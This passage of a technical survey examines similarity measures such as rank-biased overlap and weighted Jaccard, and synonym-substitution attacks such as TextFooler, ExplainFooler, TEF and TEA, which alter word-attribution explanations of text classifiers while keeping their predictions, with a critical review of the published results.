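Rank correlations such as Kendall's treat a swap at the bottom of the list like a swap at the top, although the words at the bottom may have scores close to zero. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates the problem with two invented explanations of why "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" is a positive review. Both give "great" by far the highest score, but the scores of the remaining six words rise from 0.01 to 0.06 in the first explanation and fall from 0.06 to 0.01 in the second. A reader would see one brightly highlighted word in each. Kendall's correlation between the two is −0.43, while Pearson's, which uses the scores rather than the ranks, is 0.99.

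Jukić and colleagues also compared real explanation methods with each other on four datasets. Pearson's correlation was higher than Kendall's in nearly every comparison, and they took this as further evidence for using Pearson. The evidence is weak because the two coefficients have different scales. For normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of 0.64 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.44. Between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on one dataset, they report a Pearson correlation of 0.64 and a Kendall correlation of 0.43, so the difference in scale could explain almost all of the gap.

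Pearson's correlation has the opposite weakness, since one dominant score can hide changes in the others. In another medical example from Burger, Walter and Le, "headaches" scores 2.80 and the next word, "sensitivity", scores 0.30. When the attack reaches its strictest similarity target of 30%, the text contains phrases like "agony relievers", and "vomiting" has fallen from sixth place to eighteenth. But "headaches" and "sensitivity" are still first and second, and the Pearson correlation over the original top six positions is above 0.99. That matches what a reader would see from the top two words alone, but it misses a large change for anyone checking whether the model gave weight to "vomiting".

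Sinha and colleagues report Spearman's correlation with negative values set to zero, arguing that a negative correlation makes no sense when the aim is only to measure how much the ranks differ. An exactly reversed explanation then gets the same score as an unrelated one. This change also raises the average score, for example from 0 to about 0.13 for two random rankings of ten words.

Top-k intersection ignores everything except the $k$ highest-scored words. If $S_k(a)$ is the set of those words,

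$$\text{Top-}k = \frac{|S_k(a) \cap S_k(b)|}{k}$$

Top-$k$ intersection is easy to interpret, but its value depends heavily on $k$. In a text of $n$ words, two random attributions share $k/n$ of their top $k$ words on average, so the intersection of the top halves is about 0.5 by chance. When Sinha and colleagues used L2 to attack Integrated Gradients on film reviews with DistilBERT, the top-half intersection fell from 0.77 with few words replaced to 0.60 with nearly half replaced. That is most of the way down to chance, so 0.60 reflects less agreement than it may appear to. Ivankay and colleagues report the top 10%, 30% and 50%, which helps, but the top 10% of a ten-word sentence is a single word.

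The Jaccard index also compares sets, and divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in either list:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Order has no effect, so the lists a, b, c and c, b, a have a Jaccard index of 1.

### Rank-biased overlap

LIME makes comparison harder because the version that Burger's group uses returns a ranked list of distinct words rather than one score per position. For such lists, Burger, Chen and Le made four demands of a similarity measure in their 2023 paper:

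- Position should matter, so that a fall from first place to tenth counts for more than a fall from tenth to twentieth.
- The measure should take account of the words' weights as well as their order.
- It should work when the lists contain different words, because a replaced word cannot appear in the new list.
- It should work when the lists have different lengths. If the replacement already occurs elsewhere in the text, the new list is one word shorter.

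The Jaccard index ignores the order of the words. Kendall's and Spearman's correlations need two lists of the same words, and L2 and location of mass ignore rank and need lists of equal length. Burger and colleagues therefore chose rank-biased overlap (RBO). Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) developed RBO in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* for lists, such as search results, that are incomplete or share only some of their items. XAIFooler, the attack on LIME by Burger and colleagues, uses RBO to choose its edits.

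RBO goes down both lists together. At each depth $d$ it computes the agreement, which is the share of the top $d$ words that the lists have in common, and then takes a weighted sum:

$$\text{RBO}(A, B, p) = (1 - p) \sum_{d=1}^{n} p^{\,d-1}\, \frac{|A_{:d} \cap B_{:d}|}{d}$$

Here $A_{:d}$ is the set of the first $d$ words of $A$, and $p$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the weights decline. It has nothing to do with the number of tokens. A small $p$ concentrates the weight at the top. The first word counts at every depth, and its total share in a long list is

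$$\frac{1-p}{p} \ln \frac{1}{1-p}$$

which is 69% for $p = 0.5$, 52% for $p = 0.7$ and 26% for $p = 0.9$. Burger and colleagues set $p$ to 0.75 for film reviews, 0.49 for descriptions of symptoms and 0.32 for tweets, which puts at least 90% of the weight on the top five, three and two words respectively.

Suppose an explanation ranks four words a, b, c, d. An edit replaces c with a synonym, c\*, and the new ranking is b, a, c\*, d. The first words differ, so the agreement at depth 1 is 0. At depth 2 both lists contain a and b, so it is 1. It is 2/3 at depth 3 and 3/4 at depth 4. With $p = 0.7$,

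$$\text{RBO} = 0.3\,\big(0 + 0.7 \cdot 1 + 0.49 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.343 \cdot \tfrac{3}{4}\big) \approx 0.385$$

The highest possible score here is 0.760, because identical lists of four words score only $1 - 0.7^4$. The usual remedy is to assume that the last agreement would continue forever, which adds $p^n$ times that agreement. Identical lists then score 1, and the example scores 0.565. Burger's 2024 paper gives this extrapolated formula.

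RBO meets the second of the four demands only loosely. Its weights depend on $p$ and the rank, not on LIME's scores, so its value is the same whether the first word scores ten times as much as the second or barely more. Burger and colleagues accept this and describe position as a coarse form of weighting. They prefer to set the weights themselves because they see no clear way to decide how large a change in LIME's scores matters.

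RBO has an advantage for an attacker because it responds to small changes. Burger and colleagues shuffled a list of 50 words 50,000 times and compared the top five words before and after. The Jaccard, Kendall and Spearman measures gave a similarity of zero for more than half of the shuffles, whereas RBO gave low but varying values, which an attacker can use to check whether a search is making progress.

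LIME may give many words a weight of exactly zero, which leaves them tied, with no real order. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, show that, in search results, breaking ties by document number inflates RBO because the tied items come out in the same order in both lists. Listing tied words in the order of the text would inflate RBO between explanations in the same way. One of their remedies is to average the agreement over all possible orders of the tied items.

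### Replaced words that count as changes

In the four-word example, the edit swapped a and b, which is a real change in the explanation, and replaced c with c\*, which is still third and means nearly the same. The swap doesn't affect the Jaccard index, but the synonym lowers it to 0.6. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, object that strict matching of this kind counts every replaced word as a changed explanation and so makes explanations look more fragile than they are. An attack could lower the Jaccard index to 0.5 by replacing a third of the listed words, even if all the highlights stayed in the same positions.

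Their solution is to give partial credit for synonyms. Each attack replaces one word with one word, so it is known which new word belongs to which old one. A function $\text{Syn}$ rates each such pair from 0 to 1, using the cosine between the two word vectors. Burger (2025), in *Improving Robustness Estimates in Natural Language Explainable AI*, derives the weighted Jaccard index

$$J_W(A, B) = \frac{\sum_{i} \text{Syn}\big(A_i, M(A_i)\big)}{|A \cup B|}$$

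where $M(A_i)$ is the word that corresponds to $A_i$ in the new list. If c\* is a 0.9 match for c, the example gives 3.9/5 = 0.78. Because the denominator still counts c and c\* as two words, even perfect synonyms lower the score. Burger also offers a version that counts each pair once, which gives 3.9/4 = 0.975, but his published example fits the first version.

The same idea extends to the other measures. For RBO, a matched pair adds its rating to the overlap once both words are within the current depth, so the agreements at depths 3 and 4 rise to 2.9/3 and 3.9/4. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word moved, with a penalty of $n/2$ for a missing word. The measure that these papers call "Kendall's tau" counts the positions at which the two lists have different words, and the weighted version reduces the count for synonyms in the same position. The results for the example,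 converted to similarities, are:

| Measure | c\* as a new word | c\* as a 0.9 match |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Matching positions ("Kendall") | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| Spearman's footrule | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| RBO, $p = 0.7$, four depths only | 0.385 | 0.452 |
| RBO, $p = 0.7$, extrapolated | 0.565 | 0.687 |

To test the effect on stability estimates, Burger's group attacked LIME explanations of DistilBERT classifiers on tweets averaging 11 words and descriptions of symptoms averaging 29. For each measure they ran batches of 50 attacks, with success defined as pushing the similarity down to 60%, 50%, 40% or 30%. Film reviews would have taken about 125 days of computation, so they left them out. They then rescored the successful attacks with credit for synonyms. At the 50% threshold, the success rates were:

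| Measure | Tweets, strict | Tweets, with synonyms | Symptoms, strict | Symptoms, with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching positions ("Kendall") | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard index | 88% | 0% | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 83% | 2% | 92% | 0% |
| RBO, $p = 0.5$ | 40% | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, $p = 0.7$ | 28% | 14% | 20% | 12% |
| RBO, $p = 0.9$ | 7% | 0% | 8% | 0% |

LIME's explanations of tweets look either almost completely stable or completely unstable, depending on the measure. Burger and colleagues conclude that the Kendall and Jaccard measures are of limited use and that RBO offers a good balance. The measures do give very different results, but a similarity of 50% does not mean the same thing under each formula. A fairer comparison would set each threshold by how much LIME's explanations vary between runs on the same unedited text. Burger and colleagues attribute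 the near-100% rates under "Kendall" to this variation.

Their conclusion about Kendall's tau also doesn't apply to the standard version. In one example, an edit swaps the top two words, "rash" and "body", and replaces three others. No position has the same word as before, so their measure gives a similarity of 0. The standard formula gives 0.67, because only one of the six pairs formed by the four words in both lists has changed order.

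With $p = 0.5$, the RBO score is at least 0.69 if the top word keeps its place and at most 0.5 if it doesn't. No score can fall in between, so thresholds of 50% and 60% both test whether the top word has changed. This is why the strict success rates are identical at the two thresholds, at 40% for tweets and 24% for symptoms.

The fall in the Jaccard and footrule success rates exaggerates the change in similarity. The attacks stopped once they reached the threshold, so a small increase in similarity was enough to turn a success into a failure. For the tweets whose success rate fell from 88% to 0%, the average similarity rose only from 0.46 to 0.61. The search used the strict measures, and only the final scoring gave credit for synonyms. Burger argues that this understates the benefit of weighting, because weighting can only raise the similarity of a given pair. But an attacker who targeted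 the weighted measure would choose different edits and might succeed more often than the table shows.

Word vectors also often place antonyms such as "good" and "bad" close together because they occur in similar sentences, so the ratings could treat a replacement that reverses the meaning as a synonym. Burger suggests using a thesaurus instead, rating listed synonyms 1 and all other words 0. For the "rash" example, Burger reports a weighted RBO of 0.88 at $p = 0.5$, which can't be right because the lists begin with different words and the score therefore can't exceed 0.5. An error in this direction would exaggerate the effect of the weighting, which was small for RBO anyway.

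The objection to strict matching is sound for lists of words, but it doesn't affect all earlier results. Ivankay's and Sinha's groups compare attributions by position, so a replacement takes the position of the word it replaced and no word counts as missing. In the four-word example, comparing by position gives a Spearman correlation of 0.8 and a Kendall correlation of 0.67. Both are below 1 only because a and b are swapped.

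### When a replacement splits into pieces

Attributions can't be compared position by position when the original word is one token and its replacement is two or three, because the two lists then have different lengths. Sinha and colleagues merge the tokens back into a word before comparing. To score the word, they tried both the average of its tokens' scores and the score with the largest absolute value, keeping its sign. They chose the largest score because scores with opposite signs partly cancel when averaged. For example, scores of 0.8 and −0.6 average 0.1, which makes an influential word look irrelevant.

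Taking the largest score lets a tiny change reverse the result. Pieces with scores of 0.50 and −0.49 give the word 0.50, but if the second score slips to −0.51, the word gets −0.51. Averaging and taking the largest score can also both show a change where there is none. Suppose an edit replaces a word that scores 0.6 with a synonym split into three pieces that score 0.2 each. Both methods give the synonym 0.2, so the edit seems to have removed two thirds of the word's importance. Adding the scores would give 0.6. This seems the natural choice for Integrated Gradients, since its scores are meant to add up to the change in the model's output.

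### Whether the measures match what readers notice

Nobody appears to have tested these measures by showing people pairs of highlighted texts and asking how different the explanations look. Ivankay and colleagues state that correlations and top-k intersections correspond to human judgements, but the papers they cite for this are about images. Burger, Walter and Le justify their choice of thresholds by appealing to people's natural sense of whether an explanation of a text is good, but they did not test the thresholds on readers.

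The nearest evidence comes from research on counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared seven automated measures with people's ratings. Across all the explanations, only a "trust score" correlated significantly with overall perceived quality, at a modest 0.31. The other six measures had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1, and the pattern differed between datasets. People's judgments might match RBO or Pearson's correlation better, because noticing a difference between two sets of highlights is a different task from judging the quality of one explanation, but this has not been tested.

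## Attacks that swap words for synonyms

The first attacks on text explanations reused a search built to fool classifiers. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that replaces words with synonyms until the predicted class changes. On short film reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six. An explanation attack can run much the same search, but it rejects every swap that changes the predicted class and looks among the rest for the one that changes the attribution most.

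Three groups published synonym-swap attacks in 2021 and 2022. Sinha and colleagues introduced ExplainFooler, and Ivankay and colleagues introduced TextExplanationFooler (TEF). In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022), Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues also tried misspellings, deletions and changes of word ending. All three groups attacked classifiers built on language models from 2018 to 2020 or on older designs. Their results are the original evidence that small edits can change which words an explanation highlights, but they do not measure how current models behave.

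### A search in two steps

The first step puts the words of the text in order, so that the attack spends its limited number of swaps where they are likely to have the most effect. TextFooler and ExplainFooler rank the words by leave-one-out. TEF instead replaces the vector for each word with zeros and measures how far the attribution moves:

$$I_i = d\big[A(s_{w_i \to 0}),\, A(s)\big]$$

Here $s_{w_i \to 0}$ is the text with word $i$ blanked out, and $d$ is the distance based on the Pearson correlation. TEF ranks words by how much the explanation depends on them, whereas leave-one-out ranks them by how much the prediction does. TEF's ranking suits the attack better because replacing a word that the prediction depends on is more likely to change the class, and the attack can't use swaps that do so.

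In the second step, the attack goes through the words in that order and tries a set of candidate synonyms $C_j$ for each word $w_j$. If $s'$ is the text with all the swaps made so far, TEF chooses

$$c_j^* = \arg\max_{c \,\in\, C_j} \; d\big[A(s'_{w_j \to c}),\, A(s)\big] \quad \text{subject to an unchanged predicted class}$$

The attack compares the attribution of each edited text with that of the original text. It keeps a swap only if the distance between the two is larger than any it has found before, so each accepted swap moves the highlights further from the original ones.

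This kind of search is called greedy because it takes the best swap at each word without looking ahead. Suppose replacing "press" with "hit" moves the attribution by 0.3 and replacing it with "push" moves it by 0.2, but "push" combined with "erase" for "delete" would move it by 0.6. The search keeps "hit" and never tries the better pair. ExplainFooler is less rigid because, for each number of replaced words, it keeps the candidate text whose attribution differs most from the original, and the best text with two swaps need not contain the best single swap. In one review, its best single edit changes "charming" to "alluring", but its best double edit changes "charming" to "beautifull" and "affecting" to "afflicted".

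An attack on a classifier can stop as soon as the class changes. Burger and colleagues point out that the early explanation attacks have no such end point and run until they reach the limit on replaced words or run out of swaps to try. The published pseudocode for TEF checks this limit incorrectly. It compares $r/|s| + 1$ with the maximum share of replaced words, where $r$ is the number of swaps so far and $|s|$ is the length of the text. That quantity is never below 1, so the program would stop almost immediately. Ivankay and colleagues presumably meant $(r+1)/|s|$, the share after one more swap.

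Attacks on explanations need far more computation than attacks on predictions because they have to explain every candidate text as well as classify it. TextFooler, which attacks predictions, needed an average of 166 queries to BERT for a film review of 20 words. If ExplainFooler tries 50 candidates at each of ten positions in a sentence, it has to explain 500 texts. Sinha and colleagues used 50 steps for Integrated Gradients and 500 altered copies for LIME, so explaining those 500 texts would take 25,000 gradient calculations or 250,000 runs of the classifier. For full-length film reviews, they reported results only for Integrated Gradients because LIME took too long.

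### Which swaps the attacks allow

To find synonyms without also picking up antonyms, all three groups use "counter-fitted" word vectors, which are adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Atmakuri and colleagues first tried WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, but looking up a word there doesn't show which sense the sentence uses, so "last year's taxes" became "endure year's taxes".

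The main limits on the swaps in TextFooler and its two closest descendants are:

| | TextFooler | ExplainFooler | TEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the words | Effect of deletion on the prediction | Effect of deletion on the prediction | Effect of blanking on the attribution |
| Candidates per word | Up to 50 | Up to 50 | Up to 15 |
| Stop words such as "the" | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
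| Part of speech | Same | Same | Same |
| Similarity of word vectors | At least 0.7 | Minimum set | Nearest words only |
| Similarity of whole sentences | Minimum set | Minimum set | Measured afterwards |
| Share of words replaced | No fixed cap | Up to 50% | Up to 40% |

Sinha and colleagues chose the cap of 50% because a sentence starts to lose its meaning once more than half its words have changed. They set the threshold for sentence similarity at 0.5. They call this a "maximum" similarity, but a filter meant to preserve meaning needs a minimum. TEF has no sentence filter, but Ivankay and colleagues found that the similarity of the finished texts to the originals stayed above 0.7 in most cases.

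These limits still allow many poor substitutions. ExplainFooler turned "it's a charming and often affecting journey" into "it's a beautifull and often afflicted rook", which the classifier still labelled positive. TEF often replaced the noun "movie" with the adjective "cinematographic". The vectors also seem to contain French words, since the attacks replaced "slow" with "lent", "new" with "nouvelle" and "story" with "conte". Readers would not accept many of these swaps as preserving the meaning, so later attacks took their replacements from language models.

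### How much the search adds to random swaps

To see how much the search itself contributes, Sinha and colleagues compared ExplainFooler with a version that picks among the candidates at random. They used the first 500 sentences from each of two datasets: SST-2, which consists of single sentences from film reviews, and AG News, which consists of news items in four categories. ExplainFooler chose its edits by one of the two objectives from the previous section, the L2 distance or the change in the location of mass (LOM). The average rank correlations between the original and new attributions were:

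| Method and data | Model | Up to 10% replaced: L2 | LOM | Random | 40–50% replaced: L2 | LOM | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, SST-2 | DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients, SST-2 | RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients, AG News | DistilBERT | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients, AG News | RoBERTa | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
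| LIME, SST-2 | DistilBERT | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| LIME, SST-2 | RoBERTa | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| LIME, AG News | DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| LIME, AG News | RoBERTa | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

With up to 10% of the words replaced, random synonym swaps account for more than half of the fall from a perfect correlation in all eight rows. For LIME on SST-2 with DistilBERT, random swaps lower the correlation from 1 to 0.79, and the L2 search lowers it by a further 0.15. On news items, the L2 search lowers it by only a further 0.03 to 0.09. Random swaps also produce much of the drop that Sinha and colleagues emphasise, which is more than 20% when fewer than 10% of the words change. ExplainFooler therefore looks like a fairly weak attack. The results are also a problem for anyone who relies on the highlights,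 because carelessly chosen synonyms cause most of the drop even without an attacker.

The LIME results on news items are the least convincing. For RoBERTa, with 30–40% of the words replaced, random choice lowered the correlation to 0.36, while both searches left it at 0.51. The correlation for random choice then rose to 0.43 in the next group, although replacing more words should not make the attributions more alike. These averages are evidently quite noisy. LIME's random sampling probably adds to the noise, and Burger and colleagues suspect that the experiment's design made LIME look less stable than it is.

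The groups also contain different sentences. Replacing one word in an eight-word sentence changes 12.5% of it, so the group with up to 10% replaced contains only longer sentences. Some of the difference between the left and right halves of the table may therefore come from sentence length rather than the number of swaps. Full-length film reviews avoid this problem, but on them the search does little better than random choice when up to 10% of the words are replaced. For Integrated Gradients with DistilBERT, the search lowered the correlation to 0.69 and random choice lowered it to 0.71. In a review of more than 200 words, 10% allows over 20 swaps, and that many random swaps seem to lower the correlation nearly as much as chosen ones.

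The results can also depend considerably on the measure of similarity. For Integrated Gradients on news items with RoBERTa and 40–50% of the words replaced, the L2 search and random choice give similar rank correlations (0.52 and 0.56) but very different shares of words that stay in the top half (0.45 and 0.71). The share for the L2 search is below the 0.5 expected by chance for two unrelated attributions. The two measures need not agree, because the top-half measure uses the absolute size of the scores while the correlation keeps their signs, but the difference is surprisingly large.

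Ivankay and colleagues tested TEF more widely, and the comparison with random swaps came out more clearly in favour of the search. They used five datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Average length in tokens | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Short film reviews | 22 | 2 |
| AG's News | News items | 45 | 4 |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | 159 | 5 |
| IMDB | Full film reviews | 270 | 2 |
| Fake News | Genuine and fake articles | 919 | 2 |

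For each dataset they trained up to six types of classifier. Three were older designs: a convolutional network (CNN), a recurrent network that reads a text word by word (LSTM), and an LSTM with one attention head. The other three were the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The attacks targeted saliency and Integrated Gradients on all of these types, and attention weights on the four that have attention.

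For each combination, they raised the cap on replaced words in steps from 0 to 40%. They grouped the resulting texts by the perturbed ratio $\rho$, the share of words the attack actually replaced, and plotted the average correlation against it. The area under the Pearson curve summarizes the result, and a smaller area means lower robustness. The area would be 0.4 if the correlation stayed at 1 throughout, and 0.2 if it fell in a straight line from 1 to 0.

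The correlation fell as $\rho$ rose, and TEF lowered it significantly more than random swaps did on every dataset, model and explanation method. The random attack chose the positions and synonyms at random but kept the filters for stop words and parts of speech. Random swaps had less effect here than in ExplainFooler's comparison, partly because Sinha and colleagues seem to have randomised only the choice of synonym and kept the ranking of the words.

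In one example from the paper, the headline "romanians pitch rumsfeld on base location" becomes "romanians pitch clinton on base places", and later in the text "romania" becomes "rumania". The correlation between the attributions for the original and edited texts is −0.07, while the model's confidence that the text belongs to "World" falls only from 0.99 to 0.97. Rumsfeld and Clinton are different people, so an explanation that treats the two names differently is not obviously wrong. This objection is weaker for a second example, a positive review of a horror film in which TEF replaces "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage". The confidence stays at 0.99, but the correlation is only 0.18.

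### Whether the model's confidence also moves

An attack that keeps only the predicted class fixed may push a text towards the boundary between two classes, where the model is less certain. The highlights might then shift partly because the model's output has changed. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, criticise existing robustness measures for largely ignoring such differences in output. They want a measure that reveals weaknesses in the explanation method rather than in the network.

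Sinha and colleagues reported that DistilBERT's average confidence on SST-2 fell from 0.97 to 0.82 after four swaps, with similar results on news items and full reviews. RoBERTa's average confidence stayed at 0.98 on all three datasets, whatever the number of swaps. Yet RoBERTa's attributions changed about as much as DistilBERT's when the attack replaced few words. For Integrated Gradients on SST-2 with up to 10% of words replaced, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.65.

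So falling confidence can't fully explain the changes in attributions, at least for RoBERTa. Its average confidence stayed constant, though its confidence on some individual examples changed. For example, it fell from 1.00 to 0.90 when ExplainFooler turned "unflinchingly bleak and desperate" into "unflinchingly sombre and frenetic". A probability can also stay close to 1 even when the raw scores used to compute it change considerably. A stricter test would reject any swap that changes those raw scores by more than a small amount, as Yin and colleagues did with their limit $\tau$ on the model's score.

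### Choosing the synonym matters more than choosing the word

TEF combines a ranking of the words with a search for the best synonym, and either of them might be doing most of the work. To find out, Ivankay and colleagues compared four versions of the attack:

| Version | Order of the words | Choice of synonym |
|---|---|---|
| TEF | Ranked | Largest change in attribution |
| Random importance | Random | Largest change in attribution |
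| Random synonym | Ranked | Random |
| Random attack | Random | Random |

Randomising the order made TEF only slightly worse, but randomising the synonyms made it much worse, leaving it only slightly better than the fully random attack. TEF lowered the correlation further with random order and chosen synonyms than with ranked words and random synonyms at every value of $\rho$.

The ranking mattered less as $\rho$ rose, especially for short texts. In a review of 22 tokens, a cap of 40% allows about nine swaps. The attack excludes stop words and punctuation, which may leave few other words to choose from, so it replaces most of the same words whatever the ranking. A cap of 5% allows only one swap, so a good ranking helps more.

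The ablation also suggests that the difference between ExplainFooler's ranking and TEF's matters less than it appears. If even a random order weakens the attack only slightly, a leave-one-out ranking is unlikely to weaken it much. The number and quality of the candidates probably matter more. Ivankay and colleagues chose 15 candidates to balance the attack's strength against its running time, so an attacker with more time could probably do better with a longer list.

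The published curves for this comparison cover two cases: attention weights in an LSTM on news items, and Integrated Gradients in another LSTM on short film reviews. The same pattern seems likely for BERT, but these curves do not establish it because neither model is a transformer.

### Differences between models and between attention layers

Ivankay and colleagues found no architecture that was significantly more robust than the others for saliency or Integrated Gradients, although the classifiers differed greatly in accuracy. On the five-class Yelp reviews, for example, the CNN was right 49.0% of the time and RoBERTa 67.6%. Higher accuracy evidently did not make the explanations more robust. Similarly, Sinha and colleagues found that even a version of BERT they had trained to resist TextFooler did not have steadier attributions in most of their tests.

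Attention weights in the transformers seemed more robust than the other explanations. However, the formula for an attention weight does not contain the predicted class, so a weight may stay steady simply because it carries little information about the prediction.

The robustness of attention also depends on the layer it is taken from. Ivankay and colleagues attacked each of BERT's 144 attention heads, replacing up to 20% of the words. They attacked the heads separately because the effects would have averaged out in a joint attack. Heads in later layers were generally less robust than heads in earlier ones, while heads in the same layer were mostly alike.

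They offered no explanation and left the question to future work. In the first layers, vectors may still mostly represent individual words, so replacing a word affects mainly its own position. By the last layers, each vector contains information from the whole sentence, and one swap can affect every weight. If so, an early layer gives steadier highlights because less of the model's computation has happened by then, which would be a poor reason to prefer it as an explanation of the final answer.

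### Attacks prepared without the target

TEF has to request an explanation for every candidate text. For an article of 919 tokens, the ranking alone takes 919 explanations. Trying 15 candidates for each of 40% of the words takes roughly 5,500 more. A service could easily notice someone submitting thousands of near-copies of one article, so an attacker would prefer to prepare the edit elsewhere.

Ivankay and colleagues tested this by running TEF against one model and explanation method and then using the edited texts on another. In the cases they plotted, the target was always Integrated Gradients on a CNN or an LSTM with attention, and the edits came from other combinations, such as attention weights on BERT or saliency on the same network. The transferred edits lowered the correlation more than random swaps did. With about 10% of the words replaced, the best of them lowered it by roughly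 0.4. The transferred edits were still significantly less effective than edits TEF made against the target itself.

An attacker who transfers edits to another model also can't be sure that the predicted class will stay the same, because TEF checks this only on the model it originally attacks.

Ivankay and colleagues then removed the model from the attack altogether. They divided each test set into two halves and ran TEF on the first half, with all their models and explanation methods. For each word, they recorded which replacement TEF had chosen most often, and they sorted the words by how often TEF had replaced them. The result is a fixed list of swaps:

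| AG's News | IMDB | MR |
|---|---|---|
| "reuters" to "goldman" | "movie" to "cinematographic" | "movie" to "cinematographic" |
| "said" to "avowed" | "film" to "cine" | "film" to "cinematographic" |
| "new" to "nouvelle" | "good" to "decent" | "story" to "conte" |
| "ap" to "ha" | "great" to "whopping" | "good" to "decent" |
| "oil" to "tar" | "bad" to "wicked" | "comedy" to "humorist" |

To attack a new text, the program goes down the list and makes every swap that applies until it reaches the cap on replaced words. It doesn't query any model. Ivankay and colleagues call the lists "semi-universal" because the list is the same for every text, but the edits depend on which listed words the text contains. On the second half of the data, the lists reduced the correlation more than random swaps did for the LSTMs plotted in the paper.

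This is a striking result for such a crude method, but it leaves open whether a list works against an unknown model. Ivankay and colleagues built the lists from attacks on all their models, then tested them on new texts but with models from the same collection. A stronger test would leave one model out when building the list and then attack that model. Given the transfer results, the lists would probably still have some effect.

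A defender could also use such a list to build a filter for the most common replacements. It would catch many of these edits, because few people write "cinematographic" when they mean "movie". Swaps such as "good" to "decent" would be harder to filter, because people use both words.

### Misspellings, deletions and word endings

Attackers can also use edits other than synonym swaps. Atmakuri and colleagues compared four kinds of edit on Integrated Gradients explanations of a RoBERTa film-review classifier with 94% accuracy. They used the 872 sentences in the SST-2 validation set and generally allowed changes to at most 30% of the words. For each kind of edit, the search continued until the cosine similarity between the old and new attributions fell below a threshold or no permitted changes remained.

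| Edit | Words changed on average | Predicted class changed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 1.8 | 4.3% | 86.0% |
| Synonym | 1.6 | 9.0% | 67.1% |
| Different ending, such as another tense | 2.0 | 1.2% | 39.5% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 5.5% | 32.1% |

The paper's abstract reports the highest of these figures, large disturbances for "up to 86%" of the samples, but this figure covers only misspellings. It counts the sentences, about 750 of the 872, whose predicted class stayed the same while the similarity between the attributions fell below a threshold. The paper gives this threshold as 0.5 in one place and 0.6 in another. Some of the counted sentences had changed noticeably in meaning, as measured by a sentence encoder. Requiring a sentence similarity above 0.7 and an attribution similarity below 0.5 leaves 705 sentences, or 81%.

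People often misspell words, so the attack is realistic, but a changed explanation after a misspelling is weak evidence that the explanation method is at fault. The attack misspells the word with the highest positive score, for example turning "astounding" into "astoumding". A person would still read the word as "astounding", but RoBERTa processes the misspelling as smaller pieces and may no longer treat it as praise. If the model now relies on other words, the highlights should move to them. Atmakuri and colleagues suggest that the scores spread to the other words for this reason. Burger and colleagues' rule that the top-ranked words must stay in the text would exclude most of these edits.

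The four success rates are also hard to compare because the attacks differ in their targets as well as in the kind of edit. The misspelling attack changes the most important word, while the deletion attack removes the least important ones. Deleting the least important word succeeded for only 7% of the sentences, and deleting two succeeded for 65 of 755, or 9%. The rate reached 32.1% only when the search could keep deleting. Atmakuri and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients is largely robust to deletion. It would be fairer to conclude that it is largely robust to the deletion of one or two words to which it had already given low scores, which is close to a minimal requirement for an attribution method.

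The synonym result is more informative, because the search kept the class in 91% of the sentences and needed fewer than two swaps on average. But the experiment has no random baseline. Random swaps would probably have produced some of the 67.1%, given how far they moved the attributions of a similar RoBERTa classifier in Sinha and colleagues' tests.

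## Attacks that take replacement words from a language model

Synonym lists ignore the sentence around a word, which is how TEF turned "press the delete key" into "newspaper the delete key". Such errors are common in attacks that use a dictionary. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 replacements from an attack based on WordNet. Only about 20% matched the sense of the word in its sentence, and 75% were synonyms for a different sense. Using a synonym for the wrong sense would turn "I highly recommend it" into "I highly urge it".

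A masked language model guesses hidden words from their context, so it is unlikely to suggest "newspaper" before "the delete key". Ivankay and colleagues were the first to use one in an explanation attack, and their program, TransformerExplanationAttack (TEA), produced "hit the delete key" instead. For a sports item that begins "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak", TEF produced "hoodwink at the zou: suis vs. the wave", while TEA produced "peek at the playoffs: ben vs. the steelers", which reads like a real headline. TEA also moved the highlights further, lowering the correlation to 0.02, compared with 0.22 for TEF.

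### How TEA finds its replacements

TEA ranks the words and tests candidate replacements as TEF does, but it gets the candidates from DistilBERT. It masks the highest-ranked words and takes 15 of DistilBERT's predictions for each.

The published pseudocode omits TEF's part-of-speech filter, presumably because the context already favours words with the right part of speech. It also doesn't check meaning. Ivankay and colleagues measure the similarity of the two texts only after the attack has finished, although their definition of $k$ restricts the search to nearby texts.

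The language model adds to the running time. In a text of 100 words with a cap of 15%, the attack may replace 15 words, and hiding them one by one would take 15 queries to DistilBERT. TEA saves time by hiding several words at once. If it hides 5% of the text at a time, it needs only

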